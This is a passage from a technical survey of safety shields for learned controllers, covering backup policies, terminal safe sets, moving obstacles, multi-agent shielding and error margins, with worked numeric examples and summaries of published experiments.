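| 2 | −7 | 56 |
| 1 | −4 | 91 |

Lower totals are better, so both losses favour hard braking. Any slowing down reduces the distance loss, but the terminal-set loss is 0 for a car that never reaches the set, whether it almost stops or keeps its speed. Backpropagation through time, the method Bastani used for the cart-pole networks, adjusts a policy by differentiating the loss through the simulated dynamics. The terminal-set loss is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative there is zero and doesn't indicate how to improve the policy.

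Neither loss separately penalizes unsafe states during recovery. A recovery policy for the cart-pole might therefore let the pole lean beyond the limit before bringing it upright. The shield would reject any action that relied on such a recovery, so the system would stay safe but have fewer actions available. Adding a penalty for unsafe states would probably enlarge the recoverable set.

The start states also come from the learned policy running without a shield. Once the shield is active, its interventions take the system to other states, where the recovery policy may have had little training. The same problem arises if the learned policy continues to train and its behaviour changes.

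### Training the backup alongside the task

*RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy together instead of using a fixed backup. The task policy learns to maximise reward, and the backup policy learns to avoid violations. The shield lets the task policy act wherever the shield estimates that the backup policy could keep the system safe with high enough probability. As the backup policy improves, this region grows and the task policy can act in more situations.

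An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates risk for the task and recovery policies combined, so the risk can change whenever the task policy does. The region in *RECREG* depends only on what the backup policy can do, so changes to the task policy don't affect it. But *RECREG* assumes that every starting state is in the region, and early in training the shield may allow an unsafe action because its estimate is still poor.

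*FAITH* (2026) also trains the shield itself. One network, the safety critic, estimates how safe an action is if a backup network chooses the actions that follow. The method uses these estimates to train the backup network and a third network, the filter, which corrects proposed actions. All three learn from stored experience, including old transitions near or beyond the edge of safety. The method also runs the backup policy on some trajectories to give the critic data on that policy's actions. After training, the system runs only the task policy and the filter.

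*RECREG* and *FAITH* use a learned estimate to determine what is safe, so they lack the protection that MPS gets from simulating the backup policy with a known model. A training error can make them allow a dangerous action as well as block a safe one.

### Stored plans

Instead of using a recovery policy, MPS could store the actions from its last successful simulation, as a predictive safety filter stores its last valid plan. If the model is exact, replaying these actions gives the same path as recomputing them. The plan can come from a slow planner or a person, as long as the shield has simulated it through to the terminal safe set.

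Past simulations can also help with later ones. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeSpace* that the states along a complete backup trajectory form a control invariant set. For example, the car can stay for ever within the states (7, 3), (4, 1) and (3, 0) by braking and then remaining parked. The set expansion in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* uses finite pieces of such trajectories.

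### Combining several backups

One backup policy may succeed where another fails. Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second can accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared forwards, backwards or sideways. It needs 4 metres to stop. If the near edge of a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres is 3 metres ahead, the robot cannot stop in time, but full sideways acceleration takes it past with about 0.2 metres to spare. If the obstacle has a radius of 5 metres and its near edge is 4.5 metres ahead, the robot can stop in time but cannot get around it.

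A shield with both manoeuvres can accept an action if either one succeeds from the next state, so its recoverable set is the union of the recoverable sets of the two manoeuvres. Ong and colleagues state the general principle that a union of control invariant sets is control invariant. From any state in the union, the system can follow the controller of a set that contains that state.

The shield must record which backup succeeded and use that one if it rejects the next proposal. Suppose the car has two backups, hard braking and gentle braking. At (20, 5), the shield accepts an acceleration because hard braking succeeds from (15, 6). If it then rejects the next proposal but applies gentle braking, the car moves to (9, 5), where only immediate hard braking can prevent a crash. Another step of gentle braking takes the car to (4, 4), and it hits the wall.

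With this memory, the safety proof works as before. When the shield accepts an action, it stores a backup whose whole path it has checked, and when it rejects an action, it takes the next step on the stored path. The shield may switch to another backup only after simulating it successfully from the current state. Each backup needs its own terminal safe set, because a controller that can keep a drone hovering may not be able to keep it in a landing area.

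Ong and colleagues combine the backups in a single filter that does not switch between controllers. The filter relaxes the constraints of any backup that cannot recover the system from the current state. However, where recoverable sets overlap, the proof requires one action that satisfies all their constraints. MPS with memory doesn't need this condition, because it follows only one backup at a time.

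One test of the filter used a simulated satellite that had to keep its heat shield within a fixed angle of the direction that protected it from the Sun. The satellite's motors were weak, so the invariant region around any one orientation was small. One backup controller steered towards the central orientation, and four others steered towards orientations tilted halfway to the limit. With all five controllers, the satellite safely followed a target path to the edge of the permitted region, which it could not reach with only one. Certifying five small regions was easier than finding one region large enough to cover the same orientations.

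### Choosing from a library

With many backups, the shield needs a rule for choosing among those that succeed. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a library of backup policies in parallel. For each backup, its filter finds the current actions that would keep the safety margin along the simulated path from falling too fast. The filter selects the backup that leaves the widest choice of these actions, then applies whichever of them is closest to the proposed action.

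They also give a condition under which a library is large enough. Suppose some policy would keep the robot at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle over the horizon. The library then contains a safe fallback if one of its paths always stays less than 0.5 metres from that policy's path.

In a library of straight-line paths in four evenly spaced directions, the closest path can be up to 45 degrees off the best direction. After 5 metres, that is a gap of 3.8 metres. With 64 directions, the largest gap at that distance is about 0.25 metres, so one of the paths is close enough.

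In four sets of 100 simulated trials, they compared this filter with a version that had only one fallback, and with a version that had the full library but chose the fallback requiring the smallest immediate change to the proposed action. The table shows how often each version collided or found no permitted action:

| Simulation | One fallback | Library, smallest change | Library, widest choice |
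|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a highway with an icy patch | 14% to 78% | 34% | 0% |
| Robot in hospital corridors | 100% | 96% | 12% |
| Drone in a warehouse, linear model | 75% | 82% | 0% |
| Drone among moving obstacles, nonlinear model | 1% | 16% | 0% |

On the highway, using only one fallback led to a failure rate of 78% for braking, 30% for changing to the left lane and 14% for changing to the right. Neither lane was always free, and braking worked badly on the ice. In the warehouse, a library of four directions plus stopping and the nominal controller cut failures from 75% to 8%. Using 64 directions cut them to zero and raised the average computing time only from 13 to 23 milliseconds.

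The hospital result depends partly on the library having better manoeuvres than the single fallback. Stretchers filled the corridor and moved faster than the robot, so it could not avoid them by stopping or by outrunning them. The library included policies generated during the run that took the robot into nearby rooms, whereas the single fallback retraced the robot's route.

But a larger library did not help by itself. With the smallest-change rule, the same policies still failed in 96% of the hospital trials and did worse than a single fallback in both drone simulations. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues suggest that this rule lets the robot continue along its route until it has too little time or space to escape.

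The choice of rule should not affect safety if every fallback is a proven backup policy and the model and constraints stay fixed. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for their filter in that case, because the previously selected backup always remains available. The simulations did not meet these conditions, since friction changed, new obstacles appeared, and the fallbacks did not have to end in a terminal safe set. Without that requirement, the filter has the same weakness as the plain lookahead, and zero failures in 100 trials do not guarantee safety.

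### Keeping alternative destinations within reach

Sometimes a safe fallback must complete a different mission, such as landing at another airport. In *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2023) call the ability to do this *backup plan safety*. They cite the 2009 flight that landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines, and a 1953 rule that kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport. Their co-author Lui Sha helped develop the Simplex architecture.

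Their controller plans a route to the main destination and, from each point along it, a diversion to every alternative. With a horizon of N steps and m alternatives, it must choose

N + mN(N − 1)/2

actions. For 20 steps and two alternatives, that is 400 actions instead of 20. Tao and colleagues use a method that samples many possible plans in parallel to make this practical.

The controller minimises a weighted sum of the cost of reaching the main destination and the costs of the diversions. As an aircraft nears its main destination, it may move away from the alternatives, which raises the diversion costs. The controller therefore adjusts the weights so that progress towards the main destination outweighs this increase. Tao and colleagues prove that the system then converges to the main destination.

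The optimisation problem treats diversion as a cost and averages that cost over all the times when the mission might end early, whereas a shield would check each point separately. Despite the word "constrained" in its name, the problem does not require an alternative to remain reachable. Suppose diverting at three points has costs of 1, 1 and 10 on one route, and 5 at every point on another. The first route has the lower average, 4, even though diversion is very difficult from one of its points.

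A shield could accept an action only if backup plans to two destinations both succeed, so that one destination remains if the other is lost. But it could not always preserve both options. An aircraft halfway between two airports may have enough fuel to reach either, but as it flies towards one, it moves out of range of the other. The union of two control invariant sets is always control invariant, but their intersection may not be.

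## Moving obstacles and other agents

A stopped car belongs in the terminal safe set only if nothing can run into it. The wall in the earlier examples didn't move, so a parked car was safe at any time, but a car parked on a level crossing is safe only until the next train arrives. When obstacles or other agents can move, the terminal safe set depends on the time and on what they do, and the shield can guarantee safety only under assumptions about their behavior.

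### A stopped car and the car behind it

Suppose the shielded car has stopped and another car approaches from 12 metres behind at speed 5, with the same dynamics as before. The distance between them depends on how hard the follower brakes:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower brakes by 2 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Follower brakes by 1 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | hit |

The car stays stopped in each of the following cases. If the shield assumes that followers brake by at least 2, its terminal safe set can include every state in which the car is stopped and a follower moving at speed 5 is at least 9 metres away. If it assumes only that they brake by at least 1, the follower must be at least 15 metres away. If it assumes nothing about their braking, no distance is enough, because a follower that never brakes will eventually hit the car.

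### Terminal sets that change with time

With moving obstacles, the designer needs a terminal safe set S_t for each time t. Every state in S_t must be free of collisions at time t, and the terminal controller must take it to a state in S_{t+1}. The earlier proofs then still work, provided each plan that ends at time t ends in S_t. A car in one of these sets can be at rest or following another car at a sufficient distance.

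The proofs also require an approved fallback to remain safe when the shield updates its predictions. This holds if the shield predicts every position that others could reach. Suppose a person in a corridor starts at position 0 and walks at most 2 metres per second. After three seconds they could be anywhere from −6 to 6 metres. If they are at 2 metres after the first second, the updated range for the three-second mark is −2 to 6. This lies inside the original range, so a fallback that avoided the original range also avoids the updated one. If the shield predicts only the most likely path, an approved fallback can become unsafe, because the person may turn round and walk into the fallback's path.

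### Inevitable collision states

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) introduced the term for states from which a robot eventually collides whatever it does, given how the robot and the obstacles move. When the obstacles are fixed, avoiding these states means staying in the viability kernel. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* shows that the region these states occupy grows with the square of the robot's speed.

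LaValle also considers a car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley. The car is trapped, but it can stop, so it is not in an inevitable collision state. If a lorry then drives down the alley without braking, the stopped car is in one, although nothing about the car has changed.

The definition does not specify how others will move. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff (2018) note that finding these states takes a lot of computation, and that most methods fast enough to run in a moving vehicle consider only one predicted path for each road user.

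### Passive safety

A robot with a limited field of view among unknown moving objects cannot, in general, guarantee that it will never be in a collision. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* therefore guarantees only *passive motion safety*, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. The robot has to avoid only *braking inevitable collision states*, from which every braking manoeuvre leads to a collision before the robot stops.

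This makes the terminal safe set simple again, because the set contains every stopped state, regardless of what happens afterwards. A car stopped on a level crossing is therefore passively safe even as a train approaches.

The robot must still assume a limit on how fast others can move. Suppose it brakes at 1 metre per second squared and people walk towards it at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, it takes 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. A person could cover 4 metres in that time, so the robot needs 6 metres of clear space. At half a metre per second, it needs only about 1.1 metres. A robot in a crowd must therefore move slowly. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) uses passive safety to protect against pedestrians who do not move as the robot predicted.

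The guarantee suits a small, slow robot that does little harm when someone bumps into it, but it is less useful on a motorway, where a stopped car is a danger.

### Road vehicles and traffic rules

Pek and Althoff assume that other road users obey traffic rules. Their *invariably safe set* for time t contains the states from which some control law keeps the car free of collisions at time t and afterward. At each moment, the car must stay out of every place that another road user could legally occupy at that moment.

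They assume that others:

- accelerate and brake within known limits, and stop accelerating at a set speed
- do not drive backwards
- change only into lanes with the same direction of travel
- do not accelerate while another car overtakes them
- keep a safe distance.

Pek and Althoff start building the safe set from states in which the car is standing behind a stopped vehicle. Their proof that these states are safe shows only that the car can remain standing, so it relies on the vehicles behind it keeping their distance. They then work backwards in time, adding states from which the car can reach the set without a collision.

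Computing the whole set this way is slow, so they use two rules that together identify most of it. Under the first, the car can stay safe by braking if its distance to the vehicle ahead is at least

v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ,

where v and v_b are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and a_b are their maximum braking rates, and δ is the car's reaction time. This version of the formula applies if the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. Under the second rule, the car can stay safe by swerving if it has enough distance to reach a free neighbouring lane in time.

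In one simulation, a vehicle travelling at 13.5 metres per second cut in 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Both could brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the reaction time was 0.3 seconds. The braking rule requires a gap of 19.6 metres, so braking alone was not enough. The state was still invariably safe because the left lane was free, but the car had to start swerving within 0.15 seconds.

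### Fail-safe trajectories

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, use these sets to check the plans of an arbitrary motion planner. In each planning cycle, their method:

1. predicts all the places that others could legally occupy
2. finds the last state on the intended path that is still in the invariably safe set
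3. plans a *fail-safe trajectory* from there, which brakes or swerves and ends in the invariably safe set
4. approves the intended path up to that state, followed by the fail-safe trajectory.

If any of this fails, the car keeps following the last approved plan, including its fail-safe trajectory. The proof uses the same induction as the one for the predictive safety filter's stored plan, with a car at rest as the base case.

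When the car plans a fail-safe trajectory within its own lane, it ignores vehicles behind it because the law requires them to keep their distance. It considers them only when it changes lanes. The method therefore guarantees that the car will not cause a collision as long as others behave legally. If a collision happens anyway, Pek and Althoff say they can show that someone else broke the rules. This establishes who was responsible but does not protect the passengers from a driver who hits them.

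Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments in a BMW with foam obstacles and simulated traffic, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, a malicious planner chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. To see how often the method would intervene in real traffic, they also recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich four times, then checked the recordings with the software.

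On the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and approved 6,056 of them. Pek and Althoff examined the 101 failures by hand:

| Reason for the failure | Checks | Was intervention justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
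| Solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 | no |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | no |

The unjustified failures made up 0.9% of all checks, and the longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. This is good evidence that the method would rarely disturb a human driver, but weaker evidence that it is safe, because the car never carried out these interventions in traffic, so other drivers never had to react to them.

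### People who protect themselves

Traffic law does not cover every meeting between a robot and a person. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, make a narrower assumption about what a person does to avoid an accident. The designer supplies two things:

- a *robot backup action* that people expect the robot might take, such as braking gently without turning
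- a *human backup action set* of protective actions, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering in any direction up to a limit.

The person is assumed to follow a plan that is sure to avoid a collision, whichever of the expected actions the robot takes, if they have such a plan. If they have none, they are assumed to take some action from the protective set. Apart from these requirements, they may behave as they like. Inala and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *safety modulo fault* because it excludes accidents in which the person violates these assumptions.

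A state is recoverable if the robot's backup action, together with any sequence of protective actions, brings both to rest without a collision. There are infinitely many such sequences, so the shield cannot simulate them individually. It uses *abstract interpretation*, which runs a single simulation with ranges of values in place of exact numbers. For a follower that starts at position 0 with speed 5 and brakes by between 1 and 2 per step, the ranges are:

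| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 5 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 12 | 9 to 14 | 9 to 15 |
| Speed | 5 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

A robot stopped at position 16 is safe from every follower that meets the assumption, but one stopped at position 12 is not, so the shield refuses any action that relies on stopping there. The ranges include everything that could happen, so the shield never accepts an unrecoverable state. They can also include impossible combinations, which makes the shield refuse some recoverable states. The published version adds ranges for sideways position and heading, and at each step it widens the position range in every direction by the top speed.

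The proof that this works for unlimited time has two cases, depending on the robot's next action. If the robot takes an action that the shield has accepted, the next state is recoverable. If it takes its backup action, the person had anticipated this. If they had a safe plan, they therefore still have one, and if they had none, they take a protective action, which keeps the state recoverable.

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulated driving tasks, in which a robot car merged, crossed an intersection or turned left across traffic. In place of a learned policy, they used an aggressive controller that ignored people. They ran it with and without the shield, and compared both versions with a planner that predicted people would keep their current velocity. In 100 runs with simulated people, the shielded controller had no collisions. It was only slightly slower than the unshielded controller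 and much faster than the planner.

They then asked 18 people to drive the other car with a keyboard, putting safety first but trying to reach their goal before the robot. This time the shielded controller had collisions, though fewer than the unshielded one. The planner was somewhat safer but much slower. In a workshop version of the paper, Inala and colleagues describe the shield as almost as safe as the planner.

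Both versions nevertheless report this result under a heading that says the shield ensures safety for real people. The theorem rules out collisions with anyone who meets its assumptions, so some participants probably did not brake or steer as assumed. Inala and colleagues had chosen the protective actions so that the robot could drive as aggressively as possible without hitting simulated people. They suggest using more cautious settings, fitted to data from real drivers.

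The designer can also change the robot's backup action. On a simulated highway, the robot pulled over to the rightmost lane. At an intersection where stopping was forbidden, it drove through before braking. Neither version collided with simulated people.

### How much to assume about others

Weaker assumptions about other agents cover more of what they might do, but can leave the shield with no fallback. Suppose the shielded car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at speed 5, and another car follows 2 metres behind at the same speed.

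If the follower brakes by at least 2 per step, the shielded car can brake just as hard and stop after 9 metres, with the follower staying at least 2 metres behind. Under the weaker assumption that the follower brakes by at least 1 per step, the follower could travel 15 metres and end up 13 metres ahead of the shielded car's present position, which is beyond the wall. The shielded car then has nowhere to stop, so the state is not recoverable.

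The shield cannot avoid such states on its own, because the follower decides how close to drive. It would have to assume that followers keep a certain distance, or treat collisions from behind as the follower's fault. But if the shield makes the stronger assumption and the follower brakes by only 1, it hits the car on the third step.

Pek and Althoff's failed checks show the same conflict. Their prediction allowed oncoming cars to turn across the autonomous car's path even when those cars had to give way, which caused 33 checks to fail without justification. Adding right-of-way rules to the prediction would prevent these failures, but the safety guarantee would no longer cover drivers who ignore those rules.

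Simulating more steps never makes the shield refuse more actions when obstacles are fixed, but when they move, a slower fallback gives them more time to get in the way. A car at 13.9 metres per second takes 3.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and another car at that speed could travel 48 metres in the meantime. Braking half as hard doubles both the time and the distance. For this reason, comfortable fallbacks can make a planner too cautious, according to *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

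A planner's stated guarantee can also cover more than its implementation does. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner for cars with a blocked view, which follows an optimistic plan only if a fallback remains safe wherever other agents could go. The safety argument requires the predicted movements to include every movement those agents could make, but the implemented planner includes only those that traffic rules allow.

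Other agents may also violate the shield's assumptions after it has approved a plan. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* (Pek, Koschi and colleagues, 2017) identifies the parts of a plan where this would be most dangerous. An overtaking manoeuvre, for example, may include a stretch where the car is no longer guaranteed to be able to fall back safely and not yet guaranteed to be able to finish. The method makes such stretches as short as possible before the car sets off.

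### Shielding several agents together

If one computer controls all the moving agents, it does not have to guess what they will do. It could treat them as a single large system and apply MPS to that system. But when one agent needed its backup policy, the shield would switch all of them to their backup policies, including those far from any danger.

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, let the shield switch only some agents. Their check predicts the next joint state and then simulates every agent using its backup policy at the same time. It reports which agents come to rest without a collision. The algorithm works as follows:

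1. Start with the learned action for every agent.
2. Predict the next joint state and run the check.
3. If every agent passes, execute the actions.
4. Otherwise, switch the agents that failed to their backup actions and go back to step 2.
5. If the agents that failed are already using their backup actions, switch all agents.

Step 4 repeats the check because one agent's switch can make another agent's action unsafe. Suppose car A is 12 metres from the wall at speed 5, and car B is 6 metres behind it at the same speed. Car C is alone in its lane. Each car's learned policy would accelerate by 1, and the backup policy is hard braking.

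| Round | Actions of A, B, C | Simulated braking from the next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1, +1 | A hits the wall; B stays 6 metres behind A and stops before the wall | switch A |
| 2 | −2, +1, +1 | A stops 3 metres from the wall; B runs into A | switch B |
| 3 | −2, −2, +1 | A stops 3 metres from the wall and B 9 metres from it | accept |

Car B could accelerate in the first round only because A was accelerating too. If each car had accepted its own action separately, B would have relied on a plan that A's braking made unsafe. Car C kept its learned action throughout, whereas plain MPS would have made it brake.

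Step 5 is necessary because the check counts an agent as recovered once it has stopped safely, even if another agent runs into it later. The agent that is still moving fails the check, but it may already be braking as hard as it can. In that case, the problem is the learned action of the agent that stopped in its way, and the check has not flagged that agent. Switching every agent to its backup solves this because the joint backup is safe from any recoverable state, as in plain MPS. The algorithm needs at most N + 1 checks for N agents. For ten agents, that is 11 checks, whereas trying every combination could take 1,024.

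Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with three or four agents and three or four obstacles, running 500 episodes for each combination. The backup policy braked as hard as possible, and the check simulated 120 steps, exactly the number needed to stop from top speed. With four agents and four obstacles, the learned policies alone kept agents safe less than half the time, even though their training had penalised collisions. Both MAMPS and plain MPS kept every agent safe in every episode.

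MAMPS also brought agents to their goals far more often than plain MPS, in many cases about ten times as often. With three agents, it did almost as well as the unshielded policies, whose agents could still be counted as reaching a goal after a collision. With four agents, it did much worse than the unshielded policies, probably because the agents got in each other's way more often and had to brake.

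The guarantee covers only agents under the shared shield, and it requires an exact model of all of them. Real roads also have drivers whom no shield controls. In *Provably-safe Cooperative Driving via Invariably Safe Sets*, Irani Liu, Pek and Althoff handle this mixed traffic by having the cooperating cars negotiate wherever their invariably safe sets conflict. Each car then plans towards its negotiated set, but its safety still depends on the other drivers obeying the rules.

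## Model error and random disturbances

Bastani's proof requires the system to arrive at exactly the state the shield predicted. If a gust of wind or an inaccurate model leads to a different state, both cases of the induction can fail.

For example, adding an error w of at most 0.1 in either direction to the one-variable system gives x′ = 1.2x + u + w. The action u still lies between −1 and 1. Without the error, the viability kernel runs from −5 to 5.

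Suppose the system is at 4.8 and the learned policy proposes −0.81. The predicted next state is 4.95, which is recoverable if the horizon is long enough, so the shield accepts the action. If w is 0.1, the system instead reaches 5.05, where no controller can guarantee its safety. Rejecting the proposed action doesn't always prevent this. From 4.95, the strongest correction should lead to 4.94, but the same error takes the system to 5.04.

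A shield that allows for the error must keep the system further from the safety limit. In the worst case, the strongest correction takes x to 1.2x − 1 + 0.1, which is no larger than x only if x is at most 4.5. A controller can therefore protect the states from −4.5 to 4.5 against every such error. An error one hundredth the size of the safety limit of 10 removes a tenth of the kernel. With errors of up to 1, the kernel would be empty. Even from 0, an error could move the state to 1, and from there the strongest correction could only cancel further errors while the state grew by 20% per step.

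### Safety per step and safety over all time

If w is unbounded, usually no controller can guarantee safety forever. Suppose w follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Even if the controller could aim for the middle of the safe range at every step, each step would have about a 6 in 10 million chance of an error larger than 10, which would take the system out of the range. The probability of never leaving the safe range over k steps is then at most (1 − 0.0000006)ᵏ, which falls to zero as k grows. At 50 steps per second, the first such error would come after about ten hours on average. A smaller standard deviation makes the average wait far longer but still finite.

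There are exceptions, such as a disturbance that fades away near a resting point or one that never pushes towards a limit. Otherwise, a shield can offer only a probability of safety, and the number means little without the period it covers. If every step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of getting through a whole run is:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
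|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A success rate of 99.9% per step is compatible with anything from 0% to 99.9% over 1,000 steps, because the steps are not always independent. If the only danger is a fault that is either present from the start or never appears, the success rate for the whole run can also be 99.9%. If no run fails on more than one step, the failure probabilities add up, and a 0.1% risk on each of 1,000 steps can make failure certain.

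### Constraint tightening

When errors have a known bound, a fallback plan can include a margin for them. The simplest margin is the furthest the real state could drift from the planned one. In the one-variable system, the drift grows by 20% per step if the planned actions are carried out without correction, and each step can add another 0.1.

Feedback limits the drift. If z is the planned state and v the planned action, the action v − 0.7(x − z) halves the existing drift at every step. The largest possible drift is then:

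| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 2.60 | 18.67 |
| With feedback | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without feedback, a 20-step plan would need a margin larger than the distance from 0 to the safety limit. With feedback, a margin of 0.2 is enough for a plan of any length. The plan must also leave some control effort unused, because correcting a drift of 0.2 takes an action of 0.14, though early actions need a smaller reserve. With a long horizon, such plans exist from every state strictly between −4.5 and 4.5, so here the margins exclude almost no states that a shield could have protected.

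The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger applies this idea to nonlinear systems. They assume some feedback law can pull the system back towards a nearby planned trajectory. At each step, a function V(x, z), which is roughly the squared distance between the real and planned states, must shrink to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ is less than 1, so the distance shrinks by a factor of about ρ^(1/2).

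The filter plans with its best estimate of the model and tightens every limit that applies i steps ahead by the fraction

ε_i = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)).

The designer chooses ε. For a state i steps ahead, the limit a·x ≤ 1 becomes a·x ≤ 1 − ε_i, and the action limits and terminal safe set shrink in the same way. The margin ε_i is zero for the current state and the action about to be executed, ε one step ahead, and larger after that.

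The margins grow by just enough to keep a plan available:

1. The filter finds a plan whose state i + 1 steps ahead has the margin ε_{i+1}.
2. The system executes the first action and arrives slightly away from the planned state.
3. The feedback law would bring the system back towards the old plan. After i more steps, the remaining drift is at most a multiple of ρ^(i/2).
4. The old planned state is now only i steps ahead, so it needs a margin of only ε_i. The difference between the two margins is ερ^(i/2), which covers the drift if the original error was small enough.

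The corrected old plan therefore meets the tightened limits with a horizon one step shorter, and the filter can then shorten its horizon as it does with an exact model. As long as its solver succeeds, the filter never has to run the feedback law, which is used only to prove that a plan exists. If the solver fails, however, replaying the stored actions without feedback would let the drift grow as in the first row of the table, so the designer needs an explicit tracking controller for that case.

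Another approach bounds the predicted trajectories directly. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* does this with confidence intervals from a statistical model, and uses a terminal set to keep a safe action available at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that trajectory bounds can become prohibitively large if they rely only on a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change.

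### What the margins cost

For the pendulum task, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02. The feedback then removes only about 0.5% of the distance at each step, and the margins build up quickly:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2% | 10% | 20% | 38% | 89% | 99% |

The horizon was 20 steps, so the 38% margin applied to the terminal safe set. Plans had to end within 18.6 degrees of hanging straight down, instead of 30. Ten steps ahead, the planned angle had to stay below 149 degrees and the planned torque below 0.48 newton metres, although the actual limits were 185 degrees and 0.6 newton metres.

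A longer horizon can make the filter more restrictive here, which never happens with an exact model and an invariant terminal safe set. At 58 steps, the margin exceeds 100% and no state meets the tightened terminal condition. A smaller ε reduces the margins, but the proof then holds only for smaller errors.

### The guarantee for an unknown but fixed model

The filter must also keep the plan from relying on predictions that may be badly wrong. A *confidence map* gives the set of errors that the model might make at each state and action. The plan may use only states and actions where this set fits inside a permitted error set, and this requirement also becomes stricter further along the plan. The pendulum can therefore explore beyond its data, but only where the model is accurate enough for the margins.

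Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is a permitted error size ê, greater than zero, for which the filter is safe. If the filter finds a plan at the start, the system then meets all its state and action limits for ever with at least the target probability. They assume that:

- the terminal controller keeps the real system, and not just the model, within its limits from every state in the terminal safe set
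- the feedback law described above exists near every planned trajectory
- with the target probability, the real errors lie inside the confidence map at all times
- the confidence map and the terminal safe set's boundary function change gradually from one state to the next.

The guarantee can cover all time because the system has no random disturbances. Its dynamics are deterministic but depend on unknown parameters. If a 95% confidence region contains the true parameters, every later prediction error stays within its bound, and the proof rules out any violation. Otherwise, the proof gives no guarantee. The 5% risk applies once, to the whole model, rather than separately at each step.

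The theorem covers one fixed model, but the pendulum's model was refitted after each of eight episodes. If eight regions each have a 95% probability of being correct, the probability that all eight are correct could be as low as 60%.

The theorem's formula for ê needs constants of the feedback law and of V, which a designer may not know. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead suggest simulating the system from many starting states with plausible models, and reducing ê until every run stays within the tightened limits. They chose ρ and ε for the pendulum by this kind of sampling.

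The confidence map for the pendulum was less strict than the theorem requires. Its size depended on the model's predicted standard deviations for angle and speed, which had to add up to at most 0.02. If the map reached one standard deviation in each direction, independent normal errors would fall inside it only 47% of the time. The run without violations is therefore evidence that the filter worked on this task, but the theorem gives little assurance of that result.

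### Robust shielding with a sampled tube

Li and Bastani extend MPS to systems with a known model and a random disturbance, drawn from a known distribution, added at every step. One simulation is no longer enough to determine whether the backup policy will succeed, because the disturbances vary between runs.

Robust MPS uses a backup policy that corrects the system's path. When the backup policy takes over, it optimises a reference trajectory to a resting point. It then solves another optimisation problem at every step to keep the system close to that trajectory. Once the planned number of steps has passed, a linear feedback law holds the system near the resting point.

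To decide whether a proposed action is acceptable, the shield:

1. predicts the next state without the disturbance
2. simulates the fallback many times from there with random disturbances
3. fits a box, for each step, around the sampled deviations from the reference trajectory
4. accepts the action if the reference trajectory with the boxes around it stays within the safe states and ends inside the invariant region around the resting point.

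The sequence of boxes is called a *tube*. If the check fails, a backup that is already running continues only if the state it leads to would pass the same check. Otherwise, the shield plans a new backup from the current state. The extra check is necessary because the result applies to a newly planned backup, and one that has been running for several steps may behave differently.

Li and Bastani calculate how many simulations make a box reliable. Let n be the number of state variables, p the probability that a future state misses the box, and δ the probability that the random samples produce a worse box than claimed. Their condition on the number of simulations K is

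K ≥ (n ln(2eK/n) + ln(4/δ)) / p².

With four state variables and p and δ both at 1%, this requires about 605,000 simulations. The risks also add up along the fallback. A 20-step fallback has 21 boxes, including the one for the starting state, so its probability of leaving the tube can be up to 21%.

Their experiments used 1,500 simulations. With four state variables, the formula then gives a miss probability of at least 14.6% per box, whatever the value of δ. The total exceeds 100% over seven or more boxes, so the bound provides no guarantee for a fallback of six or more steps.

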